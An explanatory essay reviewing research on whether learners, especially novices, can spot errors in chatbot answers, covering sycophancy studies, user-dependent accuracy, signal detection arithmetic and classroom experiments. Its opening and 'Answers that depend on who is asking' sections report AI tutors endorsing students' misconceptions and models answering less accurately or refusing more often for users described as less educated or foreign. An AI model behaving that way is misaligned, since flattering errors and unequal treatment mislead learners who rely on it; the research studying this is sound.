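The 14.1% depends heavily on the judge. The same two models judged the replies, and GPT-5.2 found no sycophancy in its own, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found it in 14.1% of them. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the 530 disagreements themselves and counted 520 as sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies on which the judges had agreed and changed 10 to sycophantic, so by their standard the true rate may be well above 14%. But they scored only the second reply, so some of these tutors may never have corrected the misconception in the first place.

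One objection is that softening a correction can be good teaching, since blunt correction discourages some students. Kasneci and Kasneci answer that they count only responses that endorse or substantially blur a misconception, not those that are merely warm or cautious. This standard is reasonable, but the judges' disagreement shows that it is hard to apply.

In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 900 conversations that adults, mostly students, had with 35 chatbots that teachers in higher education had configured. They looked for 29 kinds of failure, including missed errors, where the chatbot overlooks or affirms a student's mistake (for instance, by praising the answer 7 × 8 = 54), and false errors, where it marks a correct answer wrong. Each of these two occurred in at most 10% of conversations. Incorrect content of any kind, including misgrading, occurred in 10.1%.

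These figures don't measure how often a chatbot affirms a wrong answer when a student gives one, because many conversations contained no answer to grade. Four of the ten most used chatbots, for example, answered questions about the syllabus and other practical matters. If students made mistakes in 20% of conversations, a chatbot that missed errors in 5% of all conversations would have missed them in a quarter of the conversations that contained any. A language model also did most of the labelling, after its labels agreed well with human labels on 45 conversations.

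Herklotz and colleagues found that a language model's feedback contained errors far more often when the student's answer was wrong than when it was right. This is still the clearest classroom evidence that models make more errors where a student is weak, though the feedback came from a 2023 model.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

A model may also give different users different answers to the same question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Without a biography, Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly. When the biography described a user with little education, it answered 91.7% correctly if the user was American and 69.3% if the user was Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant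 difference in this comparison, but its science score fell by two to three points in another comparison, which used less educated users from the US, Iran and China.

These figures shouldn't be read as rates of hallucination, for several reasons. Refusals counted against accuracy even though they don't teach anyone a falsehood, and Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with under 4% when there was no biography. Many of the biographies were also caricatures, such as a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'". Some of the effect may come from having any biography, since Llama 3's science score fell from 89% to 67% when the user was a *highly* educated American.

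Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, ran a similar test with somewhat newer models. They might ask where the physician Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, and describe the user either as a young student who likes learning about famous doctors or as a researcher in Aschoff's field. They found that such descriptions can change whether a model answers correctly, even though the right answer is the same for everyone.

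How well a user writes English also matters, at least for some tasks. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate Chinese users' requests into English at four levels of proficiency, then gave a sample of the translations to 34 open models. Each step up in one aspect of proficiency, such as vocabulary or spelling, was associated with a response scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for quality on a five-point scale. Making the model ten times larger was associated with a gain of 0.21 points. But these were writing tasks, and the scores measured overall quality, not factual accuracy. Asking in another language can also make answers less accurate. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 models did worse on school-level factual questions in languages other than English.

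This is the weakest of the three reasons to expect more errors for novices. The large effects were found in older or smaller models, and they concern the learner's education and language rather than knowledge of the subject. A professor of literature, for example, may write perfect English but know no statistics.

### Do novices get more errors overall?

Novices also tend to ask easier questions, about facts that many sources cover, which should lower their error rate. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tested models on assignments in Python and game theory. The models were close to perfect on the easy game theory questions. Earlier models did noticeably worse on the medium and hard ones, though newer models were catching up. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) used real student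 questions. The educators' original answers scored 2.9 out of 5 on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scored 3.3. Most of the modern models scored higher than the educators, but an average of 3.3 still allows for many poor answers.

None of these studies measures both effects together, but a simple calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Let *b* be the error rate on basic questions with sound premises, *m* the error rate on questions with a false premise, and *s* the share of a novice's questions that have one. Then

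novice's error rate = (1 − *s*) × *b* + *s* × *m*.

Suppose a model gets 2% of a novice's questions wrong when they contain no false premise, and 30% wrong when they do. The 30% is within the range that Sathyanathan and colleagues found, so it is probably too high for the best current models. If 10% of the novice's questions contain a false premise, the model gets 4.8% of all their questions wrong. If it gets 10% of an expert's harder questions wrong, the novice would have to build a false premise into about 29% of their questions to get wrong answers as often as the expert.

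So the evidence suggests that novices don't get more errors overall, at least when they ask a leading model about standard course material. But the errors they get probably cluster around their misconceptions. In this example, a tenth of the questions account for more than 60% of the errors.

Because errors cluster this way, novices catch a smaller share of them than they would if the errors were spread evenly. Suppose the novice catches 60% of the errors on questions with sound premises, but none that agree with a misconception they already hold. They would then catch only about 23% of the errors they actually meet. If a researcher planted errors evenly across the same questions, the novice would catch 54%.

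## Why spotting an error takes knowledge of the subject

Suppose a chatbot misdefines the p-value, telling the beginner that p = 0.03 means a 3% chance that the reading app makes no difference. The beginner could check this in a textbook, but few people look up every sentence they read. Without an outside check, the beginner can only compare the sentence with what they already know and with the rest of the answer.

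Readers constantly compare new information with what they already know, usually without meaning to. Psychologists call this validation. According to *More than true or false*, readers assess whether information is consistent and plausible as they take it in, using their current understanding of the issue, the general knowledge they can readily recall and their prior beliefs. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* quotes a definition of plausibility as "the degree of fit between a given scenario and prior knowledge". By that definition, a statement about an unfamiliar subject can hardly seem implausible, because the reader has little knowledge for it to conflict with.

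### Three ways to notice a falsehood

A falsehood can contradict a fact the reader knows, imply something the reader finds hard to believe, or conflict with another part of the same answer.

A statistician who reads the chatbot's sentence notices that it reverses the definition, because they already know the correct one.

A second-year student who has forgotten the exact definition may still be able to test the chatbot's version on a simple case. Suppose the trial had included only four pupils, two in each group, and both groups had the same average score. The student may remember that the p-value is then 1, because every possible result is at least as far from "no difference" as a tie. By the chatbot's definition, the app would be certain to make no difference. A trial of four pupils can't prove that, so the definition must be wrong.

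A beginner would find this conclusion just as absurd, but can't reach it without knowing that a tie gives a p-value of 1. The second-year student can reach it, but nothing in the chatbot's sentence prompts them to try.

A beginner could catch some contradictions within an answer, such as a figure given as 3% in one line and 30% in the next, but noticing others takes knowledge of the subject. The chatbot's one sentence doesn't contradict itself, and a longer answer that did might not help the beginner. Suppose the chatbot began by explaining, correctly, that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, and then called the result the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A statistician would see the conflict immediately, but a beginner may think the two sentences make the same point.

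*Validation of illustrated texts* suggests why spotting an error takes knowledge of the subject. It describes validation as simple pattern matching, in which ideas match if they share enough features, even if the reader hasn't fully worked out how those features relate to each other. The right and wrong definitions of the p-value involve the same ideas (a probability, the data and the null hypothesis) and differ only in how they relate them.

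### Sensitivity and readiness to doubt

Someone who rejects many wrong answers may know the subject well or may just doubt everything. Psychologists separate these explanations with signal detection theory, which they use to study how well people tell two kinds of things apart.

Suppose each statement arouses some amount of suspicion in a reader, who rejects it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Wrong statements arouse more suspicion on average, but some true statements sound odd and some false ones sound fine. The simplest version of the theory assumes that suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong statements. The reader's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

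To calculate it, let z(*p*) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share *p* of the area to its left, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Put the average for right statements at 0, the average for wrong ones at d′ and the threshold at *c*. The reader rejects everything above *c*, so z(false-rejection rate) = −*c* and z(hit rate) = d′ − *c*. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

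d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-rejection rate).

A reader who can't tell right from wrong rejects both equally often and has a d′ of 0.

Suppose a novice rejects 15% of wrong statements and 5% of right ones, while an expert rejects 80% of wrong statements and also 5% of right ones. The novice's d′ is −1.04 + 1.64, or about 0.6, and the expert's is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. Both reject right statements at the same rate, so the difference in their hit rates comes entirely from sensitivity.

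Suppose a teacher tells the novice to be more sceptical. The novice lowers the threshold and rejects more statements, both right and wrong, but d′ stays at 0.6 because the advice teaches no statistics. If the novice rejects 30% of right statements, the hit rate rises to 53%. To catch 80% of the errors, as the expert does, the novice would have to reject 59% of right statements.

Research on misinformation has run into this problem. In the browser game Bad News, players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it, and early evaluations found that they rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, point out that players may simply have become more suspicious of all headlines. Two of them reanalysed the earlier data and found that, in all but two cases, the game had made players more sceptical but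 no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

One of the exceptions was a large study in India, in which all participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards. If the second set was easier, the players would have seemed to improve. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants, giving half the sets in the opposite order, and the improvement disappeared. Some other recent experiments they list found small gains in telling true from false.

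Advice to be careful can still raise sensitivity if the reader has relevant knowledge but isn't using it. After a warning, the second-year student might work through the four-pupil example, but the beginner has much less knowledge to draw on.

### A better reader or a better model

The residual error, the share of accepted statements that are wrong, also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the two readers each read 100 statements, 10 of them wrong. On average, the novice accepts 8.5 of the wrong statements and 85.5 of the right ones, so the residual error is 8.5/94, or about 9.0%. The expert accepts 2 wrong statements and 85.5 right ones, which gives 2/87.5, or about 2.3%. If the novice switches to a model that gets only 2 statements in 100 wrong, they accept 1.7 wrong statements and 93.1 right ones, and the residual error falls to about 1.8%.

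| Reader | Wrong statements per 100 | Hit rate | False-rejection rate | Right statements accepted | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 | 15% | 5% | 85.5 | 9.0% |
| Very sceptical novice | 10 | 80% | 59% | about 37 | about 5% |
| Expert | 10 | 80% | 5% | 85.5 | 2.3% |
| Novice with a better model | 2 | 15% | 5% | 93.1 | 1.8% |

A better model can protect a novice from errors more than expertise protects someone using a worse model. Extreme scepticism protects less than either, and makes a novice miss more than half of what they could have learned.

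To see how much better the model has to be, divide the wrong statements a reader accepts by the right ones. With *e* for the model's error rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-rejection rate,

wrong accepted / right accepted = *e*/(1 − *e*) × (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*).

The last fraction depends only on the reader. It is 0.85/0.95 for the novice and 0.20/0.95 for the expert, so with the same model, the novice's ratio of wrong to right is 4.25 times the expert's. Reducing the model's errors from 10 in 100 to 2 in 100 divides the ratio by 5.4. If the expert's model gets 10 statements in 100 wrong, the novice does better than the expert with a model that gets fewer than about 2.5 in 100 wrong.

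The few errors a better model makes may be the hardest to spot, but that would make little difference in this example. Even if the novice caught neither of the 2 errors, the residual error would be 2.1%, still below the expert's 2.3%.

Real models can differ by nearly this much. On Artificial Analysis's test of hard factual questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers more than four times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon. With the hit rates above, the residual error would be about 6.4% for an expert using Fable and 7.0% for a novice using Carbon. The novice would get fewer answers, because Carbon declines to answer more often.

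All of this depends on hit rates chosen for illustration, and only experiments with learners can show the real rates. The novice with the better model still catches only 15% of its errors, but ends up with fewer false beliefs because the model makes fewer errors.

### Does judging an answer take the same skill as giving one?

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that people who lack a skill make mistakes and can't recognise them, because recognising them takes the same skill. For example, writing a correct sentence and judging whether a sentence is correct require the same knowledge of grammar. If this is right, people who couldn't have answered a question themselves will be poor judges of a chatbot's answer to it.

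Two of their experiments test this fairly directly. In one, 84 Cornell students took a grammar test. Several weeks later, the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter each graded five other students' tests. The grades the top students gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. Like a novice using a chatbot, the students were judging answers they had not written themselves.

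In the other experiment, 140 students attempted ten logic puzzles, and half of them then received a short lesson in how to solve such puzzles. All the students then went back over their answers and marked each one right or wrong. Among the lowest scorers, students who had received the lesson judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for students who had not. Because Kruger and Dunning chose at random who got the lesson, this is good evidence that knowledge helps people spot errors. But students needed only a few minutes of instruction to be able to redo these puzzles, and most subjects take longer to learn.

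The paper is better known for its claim that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Critics have argued that much or all of this pattern is a statistical artefact. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, note that someone who scores near 0 has little room to guess too low, and someone near 100 has little room to guess too high. They had 665 students in Moscow predict their grades in a statistics exam. Their model reproduced the pattern without assuming that weak students have less insight. In the model, every student guesses their own grade with the same amount of random error, within the limits of the scale.

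*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) measured insight separately. In the study, 151 students and graduates attempted 90 visual puzzles with two possible solutions each, and rated their confidence after each one. A person with good insight is more confident when right than when wrong. Poor performers' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones less well because they had less information about the puzzles. They used the information they had as efficiently as good performers did. They were also less confident overall, as they should have been, and their overestimation came overwhelmingly from their low scores rather than from poor insight.

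These criticisms seriously weaken the popular idea that incompetent people are blind to their incompetence, but they do much less to weaken the claim that judging an answer takes knowledge. In the grading experiment, students assessed other people's tests, so the limits on rating oneself can't explain the result, although two groups of fewer than 20 students are modest evidence. McIntosh and colleagues' findings also fit the argument about novices. A beginner in statistics may know they are a beginner and be suitably unsure of the chatbot's answer, but still be unable to tell which of its sentences is wrong.

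### Why people miss errors they could catch

People who know enough to spot an error often fail to use that knowledge. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. In the original experiments, described in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be distorted. Participants still gave the answer that overlooks the mistake 52.3% of the time. When the researchers instead asked whether a statement beginning with Moses's name was true, the figure fell to 26.5%.

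Expertise reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked graduate students in biology and history to look for errors in questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students missed fewer errors in their own field than in the other, but they still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined. Cantor and Marsh conclude that people often judge truth by shortcuts instead of retrieving the relevant fact, probably because the shortcuts usually work.

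A language model writes equally fluently whether it is right or wrong, so fluency can't help a reader tell the two apart. Fluency is more informative in people, because those who talk smoothly and precisely about a subject often know it, while bluffers tend to hesitate or misuse a term. A model's fluency may also make readers less suspicious of all its answers, right or wrong.

In signal detection theory, being less suspicious of every statement has the same effect as raising the threshold for rejecting one. Suppose a text's fluency makes both imaginary readers reject only 2% of correct statements instead of 5%, with no change in sensitivity. The expert's hit rate falls from 80% to 67%, and the novice's is cut in half, from 15% to about 7%. Fluency could do more harm if the expert relies on the text's style instead of their own knowledge, because their sensitivity would then fall too.

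According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Good style could therefore make up for false content in users' ratings. Accuracy may still have affected the ratings, since an eloquent and accurate chatbot might have scored higher than either.

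A friendly, conversational style can have a similar effect. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes an experiment in which 477 people each asked a question of what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave all of them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Those who got a more conversational version found the information more credible. Because nobody received correct information, the experiment can't show whether the style made people worse at telling true from false or just more willing to believe whatever they read.

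Tired or overloaded readers may rely more on style. In Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues' *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written wrong answers pass. They also tended to blur separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. The researchers also changed the rating forms between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

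Programmers have an advantage over most readers because they can run an answer and see whether it works. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from the free version of ChatGPT with human answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. It found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions. Models have since improved so much that this figure is only of historical interest, but the readers' behavior is still instructive.

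Kabir and colleagues had twelve programmers judge pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. The programmers could search the web, and all of them tried out code from at least one answer, but they still failed to identify 39% of the incorrect answers. They picked out ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, so mistaking its answers for human ones wasn't the reason. When asked what had misled them, seven mentioned the logical, comprehensive and readable explanations, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise.

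The study found no significant relationship between expertise in a topic and missing errors. This is weak evidence against the argument about novices, because 12 participants are too few to rule out even a large effect. All 12 were programmers, so the study compared people who knew more about a topic with people who knew less, rather than comparing programmers with beginners. They could also test the code, so they didn't have to rely on what they knew.

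The evidence suggests that, without an outside check, readers need some knowledge of the subject to catch anything beyond an obvious contradiction. Even readers who have that knowledge may not use it. A statistician who skims a well-written paragraph about p-values may miss the same mistake as a beginner.

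## What learners did when a chatbot gave them wrong answers

In the hypothetical example above, the novice caught 15% of a model's errors and the expert caught 80%. Researchers who showed learners answers with known errors have measured real rates from about 15% to over 90%.

### Learning statistics with a faulty chatbot

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) most closely reproduced the conditions of ordinary studying. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics, placed it in a learning site similar to Coursera and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and other adults, worked through practice problems. They could ask the chatbot anything, and they also had an online textbook and a search engine. A button under every reply let them report a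 problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

The learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), published by the university where Li teaches. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% for a control group whose chatbot made none. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief in their ability to do the work.

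Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This fails for beginners, who often know too little to notice a conflict. Other learners, especially those new to a topic, assumed the chatbot knew better and accepted its answers without checking.

Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. They may just have been more doubtful of all its replies, but we can't tell because Stevens News gives no figure for how often they reported correct ones.

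Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Women and people who knew less statistics had larger drops in their practice scores when they encountered errors. This account links low prior knowledge to larger drops but not to less reporting, so it supports the claim that errors harm novices more and leaves open whether the novices in this experiment caught fewer of them. Everyone was studying introductory material, so there may have been too few knowledgeable participants to show a difference in reporting.

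The study was quasi-experimental, so the researchers could not rely on random assignment alone and had to adjust statistically for other differences between learners. Differences they missed could account for some of the gap in practice scores, but a gap of 30 points or more is hard to explain by those differences alone.

The detection rate may also be higher than the low reporting rate, since a learner can notice an error and not press the button. The practice scores put an upper limit on how many learners noticed an error and recovered from it. Suppose those who noticed did as well as the control group, getting about 63% of the problems right, and those who didn't notice got nothing right. About 44% of the learners would then have had to notice for the average to be 27.5%. If those who missed the errors got any problems right, the share must have been smaller. So probably no more than half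 of the learners recovered from the errors they met.

### Students judging answers to questions they could answer

Deutsch and Oca got a very different result from 38 engineering students at Duke University who had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each student looked at four of GPT-5.1's solutions to multiple-choice physics questions, two right and two wrong. Each solution gave the chosen option and a brief rationale. The students had to say, without using AI, whether each solution was correct and how confident they were.

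In mechanics, 36 of the 38 students rejected the wrong solution, and in electricity and magnetism 34 did, for a combined hit rate of 92%. They also rejected 21% of the right solutions. Their sensitivity, d′, pooled across the four questions, was about 2.2, not far below the imaginary expert's 2.5.

The pooled figure combines two subjects with different results. Only 4 students rejected the right solution in mechanics, but 12 did in electricity and magnetism, so d′ was higher in mechanics (about 2.9) than in electricity and magnetism (about 1.7). One possible reason is that students could take part even if they had taken only one of the two subjects.

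Engineering students in Deutsch and Oca's study made 22 mistaken judgements, rejecting a right solution in 16 cases and accepting a wrong one in 6. A student who did this while studying would pick up few false beliefs but reject a fifth of the correct help. This is almost the opposite of the worry raised by the paper's conclusion that students "do not reliably detect" such errors.

Students who used AI more often scored lower on the four judgements (a rank correlation of −0.36), and students who were more confident of their ability to spot hallucinations may have done so too (−0.30, which fell short of significance). The score counts both accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, and most mistakes were of the second kind, so the lower scores don't show that frequent users of AI accept more wrong answers.

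The study used only two wrong solutions, so one easy question would change the hit rate a lot, and the students were volunteers from a single university. Still, 70 correct rejections out of 76 (92%) is far above 15%.

### Finding the errors in a long solution

Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, describe a harder task from their spring 2025 power-engineering course at Georgia Tech. The students, mostly in their last undergraduate or first graduate year, received a long solution that OpenAI's o1 model had written for a circuit-design problem. They had to identify all its errors, explain them and give a correct solution.

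The circuit's load exchanges a varying amount of reactive power with the source. Reactive power flows back and forth without doing useful work, and a designer can cancel it with an inductor and a capacitor. The load's demand for reactive power varied from −36 to 60 units. A switch on the capacitor let the designer cancel the demand exactly at two points in that range, and the aim was to make the largest remaining imbalance as small as possible.

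The model put the two points at the ends of the range, which leaves the middle 48 units from both. Moving each point inward by a quarter of the range, to −12 and 36, puts every demand within 24 units of the nearer point and halves the worst imbalance. Most of the model's calculations followed correctly from its choice, so a student could check nearly every sum and still approve the design.

The solution had two other errors: a misstatement of how large the imbalance would get under its design, and a claim that no better design was possible.

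Of the 30 students, 11 found all three errors, 5 found two, 7 found one and 7 found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%, and they knew there were errors to find. Talkington and Molzahn mention one student who solved the problem before looking at the model's solution, got the same wrong answer and then didn't know how to proceed. Working the problem independently is usually a good check, but it fails when the student and the model make the same mistake.

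An earlier class had done better at finding errors in a weaker model's work. In autumn 2023, Talkington and Molzahn gave 28 students GPT-4's solution to a similar problem. It contained nearly a dozen errors, including wrong formulas and a value off by a factor of a thousand, and 21 students found all or nearly all of them. The problems and the students were different, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two models, but it suggests that a better model's remaining errors can be harder to find. Such errors may also soon disappear, since OpenAI's next model, o3, solved both problems essentially correctly.

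### Students who could see a model's answers during a quiz

In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when students can see a model's answers but are free to ignore them, which none of the studies above shows. Students in two master's courses at a German university took a multiple-choice quiz twice, marking each option true or false. One group never saw GPT-4o's answers, a second saw them on the first attempt, and a third saw them only on the second. The answers came with explanations, and some were wrong.

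In the data visualisation course, GPT-4o scored 90%. On the first attempt, students who saw its answers averaged 85%, and the two groups who didn't averaged 79% and 81%. In the computer vision course, GPT-4o scored only 84%, less than most of the students. Students who saw its answers averaged 86%, and the other two groups averaged 91% and 95%. In both courses, the average for students who saw the answers fell between GPT-4o's score and the averages of the other two groups.

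Averages moved in the same directions for the group that saw the answers on the second attempt, rising from 81% to 85% in data visualisation and falling from 95% to 94% in computer vision.

These results may mean that a model's answers pull students toward the model's level, helping those who know less than it does and hurting those who know more, but the evidence is thin. The study had 70 students across two courses, with as few as 9 in a group, and none of the differences was statistically significant by the researchers' preferred test. Stamatakis and colleagues also don't separate the options GPT-4o got wrong from those it got right, so they don't directly measure how often students caught its errors.

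GPT-4o mislabelled 5 of the 32 options in the computer vision quiz, so a student who copied its answers would have scored 27. The third group averaged 30 with those answers in front of them, which means they must have rejected at least three of the five wrong labels on average. These students had recently covered the material in lectures and had already taken the quiz once without help.

### Why the rates differ so much

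| Study | Learners | Task | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | People learning introductory statistics | Study with the chatbot and report any problems | about 15% (reported) |
| Talkington and Molzahn | Advanced engineering students | Find every error in a long solution | 56% |
| Deutsch and Oca | Engineering students who had studied physics | Judge whether short solutions were right | 92% |

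Prior knowledge may well explain the difference. The Duke students could answer the physics question themselves and check whether the model had picked the same option, while the statistics learners were asking the chatbot because they didn't know the answer. But the studies also differ in several other ways, and nobody has varied one factor while holding the others fixed.

The Duke students also knew that their task was to judge the solutions. Before seeing any solutions, they had rated their own ability to detect AI hallucinations, so they had good reason to expect some. That should make people more likely to doubt what they read, which fits with the students rejecting 21% of the correct solutions.

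Readiness to doubt can't explain the whole gap, though. If the Duke students had been much more trusting and had rejected only 1% of right solutions, they would still have caught about 46% of the wrong ones with the same d′ of 2.2. To catch only 15%, they would have had to reject fewer than one right solution in a thousand. Unless the statistics learners were that trusting, or noticed many errors they didn't report, they must have been worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

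An older experiment better shows how much it matters to ask people for a judgement. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied students in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois. The students described in plain English what pieces of Python code did, and an automatic grader marked each description right or wrong. The grader was a simple statistical model based on words and word pairs, not a language model. To produce more errors, the researchers had it mark some problems right and others wrong regardless of what the student wrote.

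They ran the experiment as an online survey, where students could press a button if they thought the grader had made a mistake, and as interviews, where the researcher asked them directly whether their answer was correct. When the grader marked a wrong answer right, students recognised that their answer was wrong an estimated 20% of the time in the survey and 37% in the interviews. Interviewees also spent longer on the feedback in these cases, with a median of 26 seconds against 7. Asking students for a judgement seems to help a good deal, but most still missed the error.

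Students may also not report every error they notice. Afterwards, 17 of the 36 survey participants said that they had noticed grading errors and not reported them all. The 20% figure excludes these students. The statistics learners had a bonus to encourage reporting, so they probably reported more of what they noticed, but 15% is best read as a lower limit on what they noticed.

The length of a chatbot's answer may also affect whether learners catch its errors. A Duke student had to judge one option and a brief rationale, while the Georgia Tech students had to search pages of algebra for an unknown number of errors. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists cognitive overload among the reasons that learners miss a chatbot's errors. However, the long solution also had the subtlest mistake, so comparing the two classes doesn't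 show how much of the difference comes from length.

The 15% figure is the most relevant to someone studying alone with a chatbot, who usually doesn't know the answer and has nobody asking whether each reply is right. The 92% figure is closer to what a student might manage when revising familiar material and deliberately checking the chatbot's answers.

### Whether the errors harm learning

The drop in practice scores that Li, Song and colleagues found doesn't by itself show lasting damage, because a learner who accepts a wrong answer may get the next practice problem wrong and then forget what the chatbot said. The experiment with the automatic grader is more informative about lasting effects because it included a later test.

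Each student first worked on practice problems with feedback, then on slightly altered versions without it. For example, the altered version might have a "less than" sign instead of a "greater than" sign. Li, Hsu and colleagues estimated that a survey participant who got a practice problem wrong had a 37% chance of getting the altered version right if the grader had marked the first answer wrong, compared with 16% if the grader had marked it right. In the interviews the drop was smaller, from 40% to 29%.

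The correct answer was on the screen the whole time. After every problem, the system displayed model answers whether or not it had marked the student right. Students who saw that they were "right" often skipped them. Others read them and decided that their own answer was close enough, even when it was conceptually wrong. Those who did realise that their answer was wrong had roughly three times the odds of getting the altered problem right. (Tripling the odds turns a 15% chance into about 35%.)

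*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a student who told an AI tutor that a piece of code removed everything except strings from a list, when it actually removed the strings. The tutor accepted this description, and the student noticed the mistake only after the tutor provided model answers.

Marking a right answer wrong cut the chance of getting the altered problem right from 67% to 36% in the survey, but made no clear difference in the interviews. The students who then failed the altered problem nearly always still understood the code. They had usually reworded their answers to satisfy the grader, making them too vague or imprecise to earn the mark. Li, Hsu and colleagues suspect that the interviews protected the other students by having them explain their thinking.

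One result goes against the argument that novices catch the fewest errors. In the survey, students who expected an A in the course noticed 18% of the cases in which the grader had marked their wrong answer right, compared with 28% for students who expected a B or C. The A students' chance of getting the altered problem right also fell more, from 45% to 19%, compared with a fall from 24% to 11% for the weaker students.

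The difference in losses is less striking than it looks, because each group lost a little over half of what it had. The difference in noticing is harder to dismiss. Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that the stronger students were more confident in their wrong answers, which is plausible because every case in this comparison began with a student's mistake. A student can get a good grade in a beginners' course without understanding the piece of code they have just misread. The result therefore doesn't refute the claim that spotting an error takes knowledge of the point in question, but it shows that a student's general standing can be a poor guide to whether they will spot it.

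An interviewee at the other extreme got every problem wrong, both before and after the feedback. This student admitted not knowing enough to tell whether the grader was right, so they agreed with it by default and learned little even when its feedback was correct.

### An experiment in which wrong feedback seemed to help

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners on an online tutoring platform to four groups, and each learner worked on twelve maths problems. The first group got accurate feedback written by a language model. Half of the feedback contained errors in the second group, and all of it did in the third. The fourth group got no feedback. The learners answered the same two questions before and after each lesson, and the researchers used the change in their scores to measure learning.

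Learners who got accurate feedback gained significantly more than those who got none, and so did learners whose feedback always contained errors. Learners who got errors in half of their feedback showed no significant advantage.

Learners whose feedback was always wrong were also more confused and spent more time on the task than those without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and learned by working through them. This fits the finding that learners who received more errors rated the feedback as less accurate. A source that is wrong every time is also easier to suspect than one that is wrong half the time, which learners have to judge case by case.

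There are also more mundane explanations. Feedback with an error may still contain plenty of correct mathematics, so a learner could pick up the method from a solution that goes wrong in the last line. The group with errors in half its feedback may also have done worse by chance, since each group had only about 63 learners. Only one of the two groups had a statistically significant advantage, but that doesn't establish that they differed from each other.

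We can't learn much from the experiment about a current chatbot that is right almost every time. KQED reported in 2024 that in an earlier study by two of the same researchers, ChatGPT's solutions to algebra and statistics problems were wrong a third of the time on average. Leading models have improved enormously since. A learner who has received forty good explanations in a row has little reason to read the next one more carefully, so any benefit learners got from constant errors would probably disappear if errors were rare.

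In this experiment, learners who knew less at the start were worse at identifying wrong feedback, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how the errors affected learning, confusion or time. In the statistics experiment, however, the errors did more harm to people with less prior knowledge.

Steinbach and colleagues also asked participants how useful they found the feedback, but the results in their published abstract contradict each other, so neither is safe to rely on. They first report that the group with constant errors found the feedback more useful than the other two feedback groups did, and later that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased.

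### When an error teaches

Teachers sometimes use errors on purpose. *AI-Generated Errors as a Learning Tool* (Sakibayev, Sakibayeva and Toybazarov) describes a programming exercise in which students find and correct mistakes planted in AI-written code. Educational psychologists have long studied a similar method, in which students explain what is wrong with a worked example. This method tends to suit students who already know something about the topic, while beginners often need someone to point out where the mistake is.

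Children may also benefit from something similar. Palo Alto University's *How Robot Errors Impact Children's Teaching and Learning* reports that children who worked with a robot that made unusual mistakes learned more. How much the children taught the robot didn't explain the difference.

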